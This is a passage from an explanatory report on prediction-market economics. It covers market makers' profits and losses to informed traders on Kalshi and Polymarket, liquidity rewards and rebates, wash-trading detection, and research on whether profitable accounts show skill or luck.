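Suppose an event has a 50% chance given public information. Of every 100 people who buy YES, 20 know that it will happen and 80 have only the public information. If the market maker sells at 52 cents, it loses 48 cents to each of the 20 and gains an average of 2 cents from each of the 80, for a total loss of $8. At 60 cents, it loses 40 cents to each of the 20 and gains an average of 10 cents from each of the 80, so it breaks even. If the same share of sellers is informed, the maker has to bid 40 cents to break even on them.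 The resulting 20-cent spread would drive away many of the uninformed traders the maker depends on.

Bartlett and O'Hara apply this logic to Kalshi. They estimate that takers there pay about 3 cents more than the midpoint. On a 50-cent contract, this covers market makers' losses to informed takers as long as no more than 6% of takers are informed. The 3-cent estimate is rough because Kalshi's archive has usable quotes for only about 7% of the trades they studied.

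Spreads protect dealers better in the stock market, where an informed buyer usually costs a dealer a few cents before the price adjusts. An event contract settles at either a dollar or zero, so a market maker who sells YES at 57 cents to someone who knows the event will happen loses 43 cents.

### What makers earn on Kalshi

If makers earned money only from the spread, they should avoid contracts where a few people know the answer. Bartlett and O'Hara tested whether they do by comparing two groups of contracts. Single-name contracts depend on one person or company, such as whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl or an executive will say a certain word on an earnings call. Broad contracts depend on things like inflation, stock indexes or the price of Bitcoin, which nobody knows in advance.

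Informed trading does seem to be more common in single-name contracts. There, a given amount of buying or selling moved the price about 15 times as much when the traders were on the side that eventually won as when they were on the losing side. In broad contracts it moved the price about 5 times as much. Yet makers earned more per share in the single-name contracts:

| | Single-name contracts | Broad contracts |
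|---|---|---|
| Shares on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain on a winning share | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss on a losing share | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Average profit per share | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

With gains and losses of this size, makers in single-name contracts had to win on about 59% of shares to break even. They won on more than that and made $4.6 million. In broad contracts they made $32.2 million, because trading was much heavier.

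These figures cover everyone who posted an order that someone else accepted, including ordinary bettors who named their price and waited. In 2025 Kalshi said that large institutional market makers accounted for only about 5% of matched bids, and more than 2,000 smaller makers accounted for the rest. Bartlett and O'Hara leave out fees. Since April 2025, makers in some Kalshi contracts have paid between 0.02 and 0.44 cents a share in fees, which could take up to about half of the 0.82 cents.

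One contract produced about a quarter of the single-name profit. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders thought the actor Mark Wahlberg would probably attend, perhaps because he had gone in earlier years. The YES price stayed near 77 cents until the day of the game, then collapsed when he didn't appear, and makers earned $1.18 million. Without this contract, their average profit on single-name contracts would have been roughly 1.5 cents a share, still well above the figure for broad contracts.

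The calculation assumes that makers hold every share until it settles. This causes errors only when a maker exits a position by accepting someone else's offer. If a maker both buys and sells through posted orders, the result is still correct, because buying at 48 cents and selling at 52 earns 4 cents whatever the outcome. Kalshi's records don't identify accounts, so Bartlett and O'Hara checked Polymarket's. The median maker position there was held in full until settlement, and in markets that depended on a single event, makers held 92% of their positions to the end.

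Often a market maker's only sensible choice is to hold its position. Informed traders all want the same side, so a maker who has just traded with several of them finds few people willing to take over its position. If it sells quickly, it pays the spread and gets a price that already reflects the news.

### How optimistic buyers cover the losses

Makers can afford these losses because other traders pay too much for YES. In single-name contracts, takers bought YES in 61% of the volume, but 68% of the volume was in contracts that settled NO. The average price was 4.5 percentage points above the share of contracts that settled YES. The gap was widest for mid-priced contracts, and those priced in the forties settled YES only 37% of the time.

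This differs from the longshot bias, under which a YES share at 50 cents would be close to fairly priced. It also varies by type of contract. The average gap was 0.2 points in broad contracts, between 1.0 and 1.3 in sports, weather and politics, and 3.1 in entertainment. That may be why Bürgi and colleagues, who studied Kalshi as a whole, mainly found overpriced longshots.

When YES is overpriced, a maker selling it can break even with a larger share of informed buyers. Suppose the midpoint is 50 cents and the maker sells at 53, but YES is worth 45.5 cents. The maker gains an average of 7.5 cents from each uninformed buyer, compared with 3 cents if the midpoint is right. It can therefore break even when 14% of buyers are informed, up from 6% in the earlier calculation.

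Makers' profits and losses in single-name contracts show where the money came from:

| | From takers who bought YES | From takers who bought NO |
|---|---|---|
| Event happened | −$8.3 million | +$6.7 million |
| Event didn't happen | +$18.2 million | −$12.0 million |
| Total | +$9.9 million | −$5.3 million |

Bartlett and O'Hara describe the two negative amounts as the cost of takers who turned out to be right. Many of those takers must have been lucky rather than informed, so the table doesn't show how much makers lost to people who knew the answer. In the table, makers made a net profit only from YES buyers and lost more than half of it to NO buyers.

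Makers earned a net $29,274 on the contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the same Super Bowl, even though some traders clearly knew the answer. Makers lost money to the fraternity members who bought NO, but takers also bought 518,000 YES shares at an average of 19 cents, and all of those shares expired worthless.

By Bartlett and O'Hara's measure, quoting both sides earns market makers about 50% more for the risk taken than only offering to sell YES. Across the single-name contracts, the offers to sell YES earned more than twice as much as makers' full set of orders, but their profit per contract also varied more than three times as much. The worst fifth of contracts for selling YES all settled YES, and makers' bids for YES made money in those contracts, though they lost money on average.

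This explains how makers can profit without forecasting any single event. By contrast, the sports bookmakers in a 2004 study by the economist Steven Levitt employed specialists who predicted games at least as well as bettors did, and used that skill to set odds that exploited bettors' biases. A maker on Kalshi can't set the odds, because other makers would undercut it, but it can profit just by having offers open when optimistic people buy.

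Takers' optimism has so far grown along with the exchange. In 2023 and most of 2024, takers' choices were roughly unrelated to the results. By early 2026, makers were winning on 10 to 18 percentage points more of their shares than they would have if takers' choices had been unrelated to the results. But makers' average losses also grew, and their net profit stayed between 1 and 3 cents a share.

### Whether makers are informed

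Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, looked at when makers receive their profit. They analyzed 738,393 trades in 275 of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, about a day's worth, and sorted accounts by how they traded. The 407 accounts they call persistent makers earned $45,300 after fees. Of this, 91.4% came when the contracts settled, and 8.6% came from buying and reselling before then.

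Some of the 91.4% is probably spread income, because a maker can earn the spread but not receive the money until settlement. This happens when a maker buys YES and NO at 48 cents each and keeps the pair. The large accounts that Doshi studied in Polymarket's 15-minute contracts usually held both kinds of share. Zang and colleagues also report that nearly all of the makers' profit came from buying, as one would expect if many of them earned the spread this way.

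The total also depends on which accounts are counted. Zang and colleagues left out 44 accounts that traded in a similar way but kept losing money. With those included, the 451 makers earned $29,000 in total.

When makers held unequal amounts of YES and NO, the side they held more of won 56.8% of the time. Zang and colleagues argue that this success doesn't come from information. In their model, a maker has to post prices before some news arrives and can't cancel them. Suppose the price is 50 cents and the news will move the value to either 40 or 60. Informed traders will accept any offer below 60 if the news is good and any bid above 40 if it is bad. The maker can protect itself only by bidding 40 or less and offering at 60 or more. Informed traders then can't profit from trading with it, so its only customers are people who misjudge the value even after the news.

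On this view, a maker who keeps making money at settlement must be posting prices outside the range that news can reach. Zang and colleagues also cite Akey and colleagues, who concluded that insider trading probably doesn't explain the returns of Polymarket's biggest winners. Yet the appendix to *Who Aggregates Information?* calls the makers' positions "informed rather than random", based on the same 56.8%.

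That percentage can't settle the matter without the prices the makers paid. Someone who pays 57 cents for shares that win 57% of the time makes no profit and shows no forecasting skill. Much of the makers' profit came from shares bought between 50 and 80 cents, which should win more than half the time anyway. Ruling out insiders doesn't help much either, since nobody has inside information about Bitcoin's next five minutes. It's more likely that the makers see changes in Bitcoin's price sooner than other traders. Real makers can also cancel their orders in a fraction of a second, so they don't have to set prices far enough from fair value to be safe from any possible news. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the price of each purchase with the share's fair value at that moment and again a few seconds later, using Bitcoin's price on a large exchange to calculate fair value.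 Zang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Their model raises the question of who pays for information if makers on an order book avoid informed traders. They propose an automated market maker, a program that always sells shares at a price set by a formula and raises the price as people buy. It loses money to informed traders, but its largest possible loss is known in advance, and each informed purchase moves the price toward the truth. In the model, informed traders go to the automated market maker while the order book profits from everyone else. Neither sample they use to study makers' profits includes an automated market maker, so this part of the model is untested.

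### How much forecasting a maker needs

A market maker needs a price that is roughly right. If it bids 48 cents and offers at 52, the midpoint of 50 cents can be wrong by up to 2 cents before either order loses money on average. If the true chance is 55%, the maker loses an average of 3 cents on every share it sells at 52, and anyone who knows the true chance will keep buying.

In a busy contract, the maker can copy the midpoint. It can calculate a price for a short-term Bitcoin contract because the contract is a type of option on Bitcoin, as *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) points out. Pricing is harder for a new contract that resembles no other. The first maker has to estimate the probability, which is forecasting, although it can start with a wide spread and adjust as people trade.

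A maker who learns the price this way depends on other people's forecasts. In simulations in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), makers' profits tended to rise as the market became better informed. Makers lost the most to informed traders when the price was far from the true value, which happened more often when informed traders were few. If this holds on real exchanges, makers are better off with a steady supply of good forecasters than with a few who appear occasionally.

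A maker also needs to know when to withdraw its orders. On January 20, 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during its earnings interview. Three minutes in, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said "Warner Brothers", and the YES price jumped to about 90 cents. But the rules required the exact phrase "Warner Bros". Over the next 40 minutes, traders who understood this bought 210,000 NO shares while others bought 71,000 YES shares, and the YES price fell below 40 cents. Makers lost $85,407 during the interview. They could have avoided the loss by reading the rules carefully or by withdrawing their orders before the scheduled interview.

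When there is no schedule to follow, a maker can watch for one-sided trading. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading into blocks of $500 and measured how one-sided the previous 20 blocks were. They used only prices between 30 and 70 cents, because trading naturally becomes one-sided once the result is nearly certain. In single-name contracts, makers earned between $36 and $46 per block in the four-fifths of cases with the most balanced trading. In the remaining fifth, where about 95% of the money was on one side, they lost $12 per block. A maker who had stopped quoting in that fifth would have earned about 8% more in total.

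The direction of trading was informative about the outcome. In the most lopsided fifth of blocks, 35.9% of those dominated by YES buyers were in contracts that settled YES, compared with 22.0% of those dominated by NO buyers. These results come from only 534 contracts, so the exact dollar amounts are uncertain.

The same signal was useless in broad contracts, where a run of YES buying usually meant that Bitcoin or a stock index had just risen. Those contracts settled YES half the time whichever side dominated. In weather contracts the signal was reversed, with 39.7% settling YES when YES buyers dominated and 65.8% when NO buyers did. Weather traders tend to react to the same forecasts, and they often seem to overreact. A maker therefore has to know which kind of contract it is trading, but it can learn that from public records.

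Until August 2026, settlement manipulation gave makers in short Bitcoin contracts another reason to withdraw. Dai and colleagues estimate that over about two months, makers earned $3.1 million in normal five-minute windows and lost $0.6 million in the tenth of windows most likely to have been manipulated. Zang and colleagues cite a finding by Dai's team that makers sharply reduced the number of shares on offer when the result was still close near the end. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) finds that across Polymarket more generally, contracts near resolution didn't have fewer shares on offer, after accounting for their length, price and trading volume. But it compares different contracts at one moment, so it doesn't show whether makers pull back from a particular contract as its end approaches.

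None of these decisions requires a better estimate of the event than the public could make. Copying the midpoint, pausing before a scheduled announcement and watching for one-sided trading all use public information, so they pass the replacement test. Even the trading signal depends on other people's knowledge, since it works only when somebody else has learned something.

Knowing that YES is overpriced comes closer to forecasting. A forecaster who lowered single-name prices in the forties to match how often those contracts settled YES would improve the average Brier score by about 0.007, far more than by correcting a 5-cent longshot. But a maker can profit from the optimism without knowing about it. A maker that always uses the midpoint as its forecast has no accuracy edge, yet it still sells to the same eager buyers. It would probably earn less than the average of 1.91 cents, because makers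 that withdraw their quotes faster would leave it with more of the informed orders.

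## Collecting platform rewards for posted orders and trading volume

Traders avoid contracts with no posted offers, and makers have little reason to post offers where nobody trades. Exchanges try to solve this by paying makers directly, so that new or quiet contracts have some orders before the spread alone would make posting them worthwhile.

### How Polymarket scores an order

Each contract in the program has a daily pool of money, a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint, according to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*. An order's score is its size multiplied by ((v − s)/v)², where v is the maximum distance and s is the order's distance from the midpoint. If v is 3 cents, each share posted 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44 and each share posted 2 cents away scores 0.11.

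Polymarket adds up a trader's scores for orders to buy YES and orders to sell YES separately, and counts the lower total. Under its spring 2026 rules, a trader who posts on only one side gets a third of that side's score. One-sided orders score nothing if the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90 cents.

Once a minute, at a random moment, Polymarket records the order book and calculates each trader's share of the total score, then divides the day's pool by these shares. Every minute has the same weight, so with a $100 pool, a trader who is alone in the order book at 4 a.m. earns about 7 cents a minute.

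Suppose the pool is $100, the midpoint is 50 cents and the maximum distance is 3 cents. Ann bids for 1,000 YES shares at 49 cents and offers 1,000 at 51. Ben bids for 1,000 at 48 and offers 1,000 at 52. Ann scores 444 on each side and Ben scores 111, so if nothing changes all day, Ann gets $80 and Ben gets $20. They keep this money whether or not the event happens.

Now suppose Ben works out that the true chance is 60%. He cancels his offer to sell and raises his bid to 49 cents. His forecast is better than the market's, but he is posting on only one side, so he scores 148 to Ann's 444 and gets $25. If he had ignored his forecast and copied Ann's orders, he would have received $50. He would also have risked selling shares worth 60 cents for 51, and 278 such sales would have cost him the extra $25.

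The pools vary widely in size. In April 2026 Polymarket offered more than $5 million for sports and video-game contests, including $10,000 for each English Premier League match and $25 for each American Hockey League game. It assigned $7,200 of the $10,000 to orders posted during play, when a goal can leave a maker with a stale quote. In August it set aside up to $1 million more for short-term crypto contracts while it changed how they settle.

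### Rebates, interest and Kalshi's programs

Traders earn liquidity rewards for keeping orders posted and maker rebates when their orders are filled. Under Polymarket's *Maker Rebates*, a maker receives part of the fee that takers pay when they accept its orders. A maker qualifies for the standard program with $200,000 of weighted volume in 30 days. In the fourth tier, a maker receives 15% of the fee, or about 0.19 cents on a 50-cent share with a taker fee of 1.25 cents.

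Polymarket began paying rebates in January 2026 on 15-minute crypto contracts, giving makers all of the fees for one weekend and 20% the following week. Its launch fee table lists a fee of 78 cents on 100 shares priced at 50 cents each. That is half the amount DeFi Rate reported, and it supports the lower of the two readings of the January fee.

Polymarket has also paid interest on some positions. In March 2026, it offered 4% a year on holdings in 13 long-running markets, such as the 2028 presidential election, and valued them hourly at the midpoint price. A trader could hold one YES and one NO share and earn about 4 cents a year on the pair without any view of the election. Polymarket offered the interest to keep long-term prices accurate. Without it, traders pay less for a NO share that is certain to win because they must wait for the payout, and this keeps the price of the worthless YES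 share too high. Traders who earn 4% while they wait can pay almost a dollar for the NO share.

Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* runs until January 1, 2027, although Kalshi can change or end it sooner. It is open to most regular US members, but not to customers who trade through outside brokers. Kalshi records the order book every second and scores orders by size and closeness to a reference price. Each market has its own reward pool and schedule, according to Kalshi's *Liquidity and Volume Incentive Programs*.

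Large firms can earn money under separate agreements. In Kalshi's Liquidity Provider Program, firms that have signed a market-maker agreement can bid in an auction by naming the smallest payment they would accept for meeting Kalshi's requirements in a group of contracts. A sensible firm would ask for at least its expected losses minus its expected earnings from the spread.

### When an order fills

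Ann's $80 a day is unrealistically high for two orders that tie up only $980. If Ben leaves and 19 other traders post the same orders as Ann, each of the 20 gets $5 a day.

If someone who knows that the event will happen buys Ann's 1,000 shares at 51 cents, she loses $490, which is 98 days of rewards. Suppose this happens once a year in a quiet contract, and she moves on to a similar one each time. She makes $1,335 a year. If it happens once a month, she loses about $340 a month. (Both figures leave out trades with uninformed people, which earn her a cent a share.)

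This is why a reward farmer, a trader who posts orders mainly to collect the rewards, prefers contracts in which orders seldom fill. Picking these contracts takes some judgment about when news is likely, but none about which outcome it will favor. The farmer can also post orders farther from the midpoint, though the squared term then sharply reduces the reward. An exchange wants nearly the opposite, since an order is most useful to other traders when they can trade against it. Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program*, a similar scheme at a smaller exchange, also scores orders whether or not they fill.

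Farmers compete for safe contracts too. Struct's *Markets with Rewards*, a third-party listing, shows a contract on a US–Iran ceasefire in April 2026 trading at 99.9 cents. It offered a reward of $152 and had $51.5 million of liquidity, or about $3 of reward per million dollars. A contract on whether the wider conflict would end traded at 52 cents and offered about $179 per million. This is consistent with makers crowding into contracts where they have little to lose, but it is weak evidence. Sponsors can add to the rewards that Polymarket pays, and both contracts had several sponsors, so the rewards partly reflect how much the sponsors chose to give. The liquidity figures may also include orders too far from the midpoint to earn rewards.

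### How much of makers' profit comes from rewards

Bartlett and O'Hara judge Kalshi's rewards negligible compared with makers' trading profits, because Kalshi pays only small fixed pools on selected markets and excludes its designated market makers from the program.

Rewards have mattered much more on Polymarket. *Market Making Mechanisms and Liquidity Dynamics in Blockchain-Based Prediction Markets* (Singh, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, traced every payment from Polymarket's reward contract between November 2023 and July 2025, about $9.3 million in total. One account received just over $1 million, and the top five received about 22% of the total. More than 46,000 other accounts shared the rest, an average of about $155 each.

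Singh also estimated what makers earned from the spread in a sample of 3,100 markets. Three accounts are on both the list of the 20 largest spread profits and the list of the ten largest reward totals:

| Sampled markets traded | Estimated spread profit | Rewards | Rewards as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 734 | $286,100 | $264,727 | 48% |
| 754 | $216,000 | $171,122 | 44% |
| 321 | $36,200 | $145,887 | 80% |

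These percentages are rough and may be too high, because the rewards cover all of Polymarket's markets while the spread profits cover only the sample. Singh also valued leftover shares at the maker's last trade price, which leaves out gains and losses at settlement. And three accounts near the top of both lists don't represent makers in general. Still, the account that received $1 million isn't on the list of spread profits, which goes down to $34,900, so rewards may have been most of its income.

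Singh estimates that 599 of 787 makers were profitable from the spread alone, even without rewards. But the rewards probably affected where makers posted their orders. Their average spread was 2.3 cents, which Singh notes is within the usual limit for earning rewards.

Polymarket's spending on rewards has since grown a lot. The $5 million it offered for sports in April 2026 is more than half of what Singh found it had paid over 20 months. Trading has grown too, so rewards could now make up a larger or smaller share of makers' profit.

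### Trading with oneself to earn a future reward

Some programs pay for volume instead of posted orders. Kalshi started one in September 2025, with a listed end date of September 1, 2026, in which a member responsible for 10% of a market's trading received 10% of that market's reward pool. Such a program gives people a reason to trade back and forth with a friend. Kalshi's *Combo Incentive Program* excludes trades between two participants, and Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* describes limits meant to prevent coordinated trading. *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the CFTC, a US regulator, issued guidance in August 2026 signaling closer scrutiny of exchanges' filings for incentive programs.

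On Polymarket's main exchange, the expected reward was a token. Cryptocurrency companies often launch a digital token with an airdrop, which gives some of it to early users based on how much they used the service. Fortune (2024) noted a report that Polymarket had considered launching a token, and Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it planned an airdrop. A trader who expected volume to count could raise theirs by trading between two of their own accounts. Polymarket charged no fees at the time and didn't check users' identities.

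The Columbia University estimates of this wash trading come from *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which covers every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 12, 2025. Each account's starting score is the share of its volume in markets where it closed out a position at least once. Honest market makers also score highly on this measure, because they buy and sell all day. So the method repeatedly replaces each account's score with the average of its starting score and its trading partners' current scores.

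Suppose a market maker starts with a score of 1 and trades only with buy-and-hold customers, who start at 0 and trade only with makers like this one. The maker's score settles at two thirds and its customers' scores at one third. Accounts that all start at 1 and trade only with each other stay at 1. Sirolly and colleagues count a trade as likely wash trading if both accounts score above a cutoff, which they set separately for each market between 0.8 and 0.99.

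The paper flagged about 24% of all shares ever traded on Polymarket as wash trading. Wash trading was rare before mid-2024, peaked that December at almost 60% of weekly volume, then fell sharply in 2025 before picking up again in October. Over the whole period, the paper flagged 45% of volume in sports, 17% in elections, 12% in politics and 3% in crypto.

These percentages count shares, not dollars, and wash traders often used very cheap shares. Traders exchanged 326.5 million shares in a contract on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, but paid only $2.6 million for them. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 98.5% of that share volume.

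There is no list of confirmed wash trades to check the method against. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, concluded in 2024 that about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market was probably wash trading, but Sirolly and colleagues flagged none in the two largest contracts on that election because no cutoff cleanly separated suspicious accounts from the rest. They also can't tell whether wash trading fell in mid-2025 or took a form that the method doesn't detect.

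The evidence is stronger for some groups of accounts. Sirolly and colleagues found 1,028 accounts connected by direct transfers and traced much of the money back to a single account. These accounts traded $407 million, almost all of it on sports, and lost only $511. The method doesn't use transfer data, but it flagged 99.9% of the trading among these accounts.

Polymarket now charges takers in most categories, and at its sports rate of up to 1.25 cents a share, trading on that scale could cost millions of dollars in fees. Rebates would return only part of that. But Polymarket still charges nothing on geopolitical contracts, and ReadWrite's 2026 report of suspicious trades in election markets suggests that fees haven't ended the practice.

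Wash trading also makes the profits of individual accounts misleading. Another group of 514 accounts traded $109 million, 99.8% of it with each other. Together they gained only $1,347, but each account gained or lost $17,134 on average, because some won what others lost. Anyone who ranked Polymarket's accounts by profit could mistake one of the winners for a good forecaster.

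## Which Polymarket accounts make money, and how

In theory, accurate forecasters should make money in a prediction market. Suppose a trader with $1,000 thinks an event has a 60% chance, and puts $600 on YES and $400 on NO. If each share costs 50 cents, they get 1,200 YES shares and 800 NO shares, and end up with $1,200 if the event happens and $800 if it doesn't. In general, a trader who divides all their money in proportion to their beliefs multiplies it by the probability they gave the outcome that occurs, divided by the market's price for that outcome.

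(The 800 pairs are worth $800 whatever happens, so the trader could get the same result by spending $200 on YES and keeping the rest in cash. Gamblers know this way of sizing bets as the Kelly criterion.)

Now suppose several traders each bet this way on a hundred events in a row. Each event has a true chance of 60%, and sixty of them happen:

| Trader's estimate | Price of YES | $1,000 becomes |
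|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 cents | $7,490 |
| 50% | 50 cents | $1,000 |
| 75% | 50 cents | $33 |
| 60% | 54 cents | $2,080 |
| 50% | 46 cents | $6,850 |

Among the three traders who pay 50 cents, the most accurate one ends up richest. The trader who says 75% also bets on YES every time, but loses almost everything because 75% is further from the truth than the market's 50%. Forecasters are sometimes graded by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. For each of these traders, the logarithm of their growth in wealth exactly equals their total log score minus the market's.

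Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock showed in 2012 that when everyone in a market bets this way, the price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. Each result moves money toward the traders who thought it more likely, so the price becomes nearly as accurate as the best trader without anyone having to know who that is. Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) shows more generally that if traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible outcome, those with less accurate beliefs eventually lose nearly all their wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. This can fail when some bets aren't available.

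In the last two rows of the table, traders no longer all pay the same price. The trader who says 60% and pays 54 cents has perfect estimates, but makes only a sixth as much profit as the equally accurate trader who pays 50 cents. The trader in the last row is no more accurate than a market at 50 cents, but buys at 46 cents and makes more than five times as much profit as the perfect forecaster who pays 54 cents.

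Several of the strategies described so far break this assumption, since makers and fast traders get prices that other people don't. They break other assumptions too, because an arbitrageur's stake depends on how many shares are on offer, not on a belief, and platform rewards pay people regardless of the outcome. The theory also depends on bad forecasters running out of money, but on a real exchange new ones keep arriving, and an account that lost everything last month can deposit more.

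Profit also depends on bet size. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) examines why forecasters who are more accurate than a market can still lose money. It derives a betting strategy that turns accuracy into expected profit, and concludes that essentially no other strategy does so reliably. The strategy is closely tied to the rules for scoring forecasts.

Researchers noticed the difference between makers and takers long before Polymarket. In *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made* (2004), Oliven and Rietz studied trading on the 1992 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets. Traders could always buy a complete set of contracts from the exchange for a dollar, so we can identify some mistakes without knowing who won. Suppose someone pays 46 cents for a contract when the other contracts in the set would sell for a total of 57 cents. They could have bought the set,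 sold the others and kept the same contract for 43 cents. Takers made these mistakes far more often than makers did. Oliven and Rietz used this to explain how a market can have sensible prices even if many of its traders make mistakes.

### Why picking winners isn't enough

In the best-known study of Polymarket's accounts, Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, analyzed 222 million trades made between November 2022 and February 2026. According to LeCompte, in *Prediction Versus Execution*, Della Vedova labeled 73,935 accounts as bots because they made more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total. Most of the other 1.9 million accounts made between 2 and 1,000 trades.

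Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports that retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while the bots picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. That is more than three times the highest estimate of a year's arbitrage profit on Polymarket, so the bots must have also made money in ways other than arbitrage.

Della Vedova splits each trade into direction (whether the trader picked the winning side) and execution (how good the price was). The two are nearly unrelated; among human traders, one explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. On average, bots bought more than eight days before a contract resolved, and casual traders about three days before. This timing difference accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage, and the rest came from earning the spread and placing orders better.

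The win rates are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Every trade has a winning side and a losing side, so win rates across all traders have to average about 50%, however well people forecast. Whether a given win rate is profitable also depends on the price paid. Someone who buys at 90 cents and wins 85% of the time loses money, while someone who buys at 10 cents and wins 15% of the time makes a large profit. The retail traders' 51.3% therefore isn't evidence that they forecast better than the bots, since they may have bought more favorites.

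A better benchmark is the win rate implied by the prices, and Della Vedova finds that no group beat it. This is hard to reconcile with the bots' $133 million profit. If a group holds its shares until they settle, and every share is weighted equally, its average profit per share is its win rate minus the average price it paid. Both results can be true only if the bots did better on their larger trades, or if the benchmark uses a price other than the one they paid.

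The label "bot" also covers very different accounts. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino applied Della Vedova's definition to accounts active since the start of 2025. The bots made $131 million as a group, and everyone else lost the same amount. But most of the bots lost money too, and the profit went mainly to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each. Accounts that keep trading are also more likely to meet the definition than accounts that quit, and the same is true of the group that made a million trades in Bitcoin contracts.

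Della Vedova repeated the analysis on 14.1 million stock option contracts. Direction and execution were again largely separate, but among options traders the more accurate groups also earned more. He attributes the difference to options traders having more ways to profit from being right, because they choose a price level and an expiry date as well as a side.

### How concentrated the profits are

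*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) covers 588 million Polymarket trades, totaling $67 billion in volume. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits, and about 69% of users lost money. Successful accounts mostly posted offers at prices that proved favorable once the contracts settled and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful accounts mostly accepted existing offers.

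But posting offers doesn't guarantee a profit. Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers, reports that the biggest losers also make markets. Paying the spread doesn't explain most of the losses either. A 2026 blog summary of the study, also titled *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, reports that only about a fifth of the losing accounts would have made money without the cost of accepting other people's offers.

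Critics of such studies say concentrated profits are normal. Advisor Perspectives (2026) points out that 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits in 2015, and that 97% of Brazilian futures traders who kept trading for more than 300 days lost money. This is a fair argument against singling out Polymarket, but it doesn't show whether the winners are skilled, because luck can also concentrate profits.

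Suppose 990 people bet $10 each on a coin flip at even odds, and ten people bet $10,000 each. About 495 of the small bettors win $10 each, and about five of the large ones win $10,000 each. Those five are 1% of the winners, and they take 91% of the profits without any skill.

Both stakes and profits on Polymarket are concentrated in a small share of accounts. In the markets on the 2026 world championship of the video game Dota 2, the top 1% of accounts supplied 72.8% of the money (Chepkova, 2026, *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading*). In the markets on the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than half of the accounts lost money, and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, about $23 million (CBS News, *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*). We can't infer much about skill from these figures without knowing how much each account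 staked.

The Dota 2 analysis, by a firm called Predictbook, found that 5,004 accounts whose results came mainly from buying and selling before the matches ended gained $7.58 million. The other 16,932 accounts, whose results depended mainly on the final outcome, lost $7.61 million. This split may not show that trading beats forecasting, because people's selling habits could produce much of it. People often sell shares that have risen from 50 cents to 95, so the gain counts as trading, but they have little reason to sell shares that have fallen to 2 cents, so the loss counts as a bet on the outcome. Predictbook sorted the accounts after the fact, and the two groups might have been equally good at picking teams.

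Profits from a single large event can be just as misleading. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that traders who bought Donald Trump's contracts in 2024 made money whether or not they had overpaid. The study compared profits by zip code to check whether traders in Republican areas were better forecasters. Among zip codes that voted the same way in 2024, traders earned less in those that had been more Republican in 2020. Profits were higher where the vote had shifted toward Trump, which is where his buyers lived. Thousands of traders can profit from the same election, but it is only one piece of evidence about how well they forecast.

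### Separating skill from luck

Researchers can test whether an account's profit is luck by simulating copies of the account that keep the size and timing of its trades but choose sides at random. If the real account did much better than the copies, its choice of sides probably reflected some information.

Roberto Gomez-Cram and three colleagues at London Business School and Yale applied this idea to 1.72 million accounts that traded about $13.8 billion from 2023 to 2025. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that they classified 3.1% of accounts as skilled traders and another 0.1% as market makers. Together, the two groups took just over 30% of the profits. According to Gomez-Cram's summary, *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, this minority produces most of the price discovery. Its trades predict later prices and final outcomes, and it reacts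 to news as soon as it arrives. Everyone else supplies most of the trading volume, and their losses fund the minority's profits.

Luck alone could produce a figure of about 3%. An account that buys a hundred unrelated contracts at 50 cents, choosing sides by coin flip, has a 2.8% chance of winning at least sixty. If all 1.72 million accounts did this, about 49,000 would win that many. The better evidence of skill is that 44% of the traders classed as skilled still qualified in a later period. If luck had put them in the group, only a few percent would have qualified again.

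Most accounts that pass this test are not at the top of the profit rankings. Only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed skill, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*. Nearly 70% of the profits went to winners whose results the researchers couldn't distinguish from luck, though some of these winners may have been skilled but traded too little to prove it.

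Services that sell lists of Polymarket's "smart money" mostly rely on past profits and win rates. To test how useful such lists are, Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, picked 1,101 accounts that had made money over the previous 90 and 180 days and had won at least 60% and 65% of their bets in those periods. Accounts in this group that had made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next week, compared with those that hadn't. But much of this difference came from accounts whose profit in the first week was exactly zero, many of which were probably inactive. Without them, knowing one week's result improved the Brier score for predicting the next week's only from 0.2480 to 0.2459.

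The screening method has the same weakness as any win rate, because an account can win 65% of its bets just by buying favorites. About 40% of the accounts whose prices Jia and Sun could assess preferred expensive shares. In their simulations, when a statistical test treated related bets as independent, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the accounts it identified as skilled were just lucky. A test that accounted for the connections between bets kept this share below 1%.

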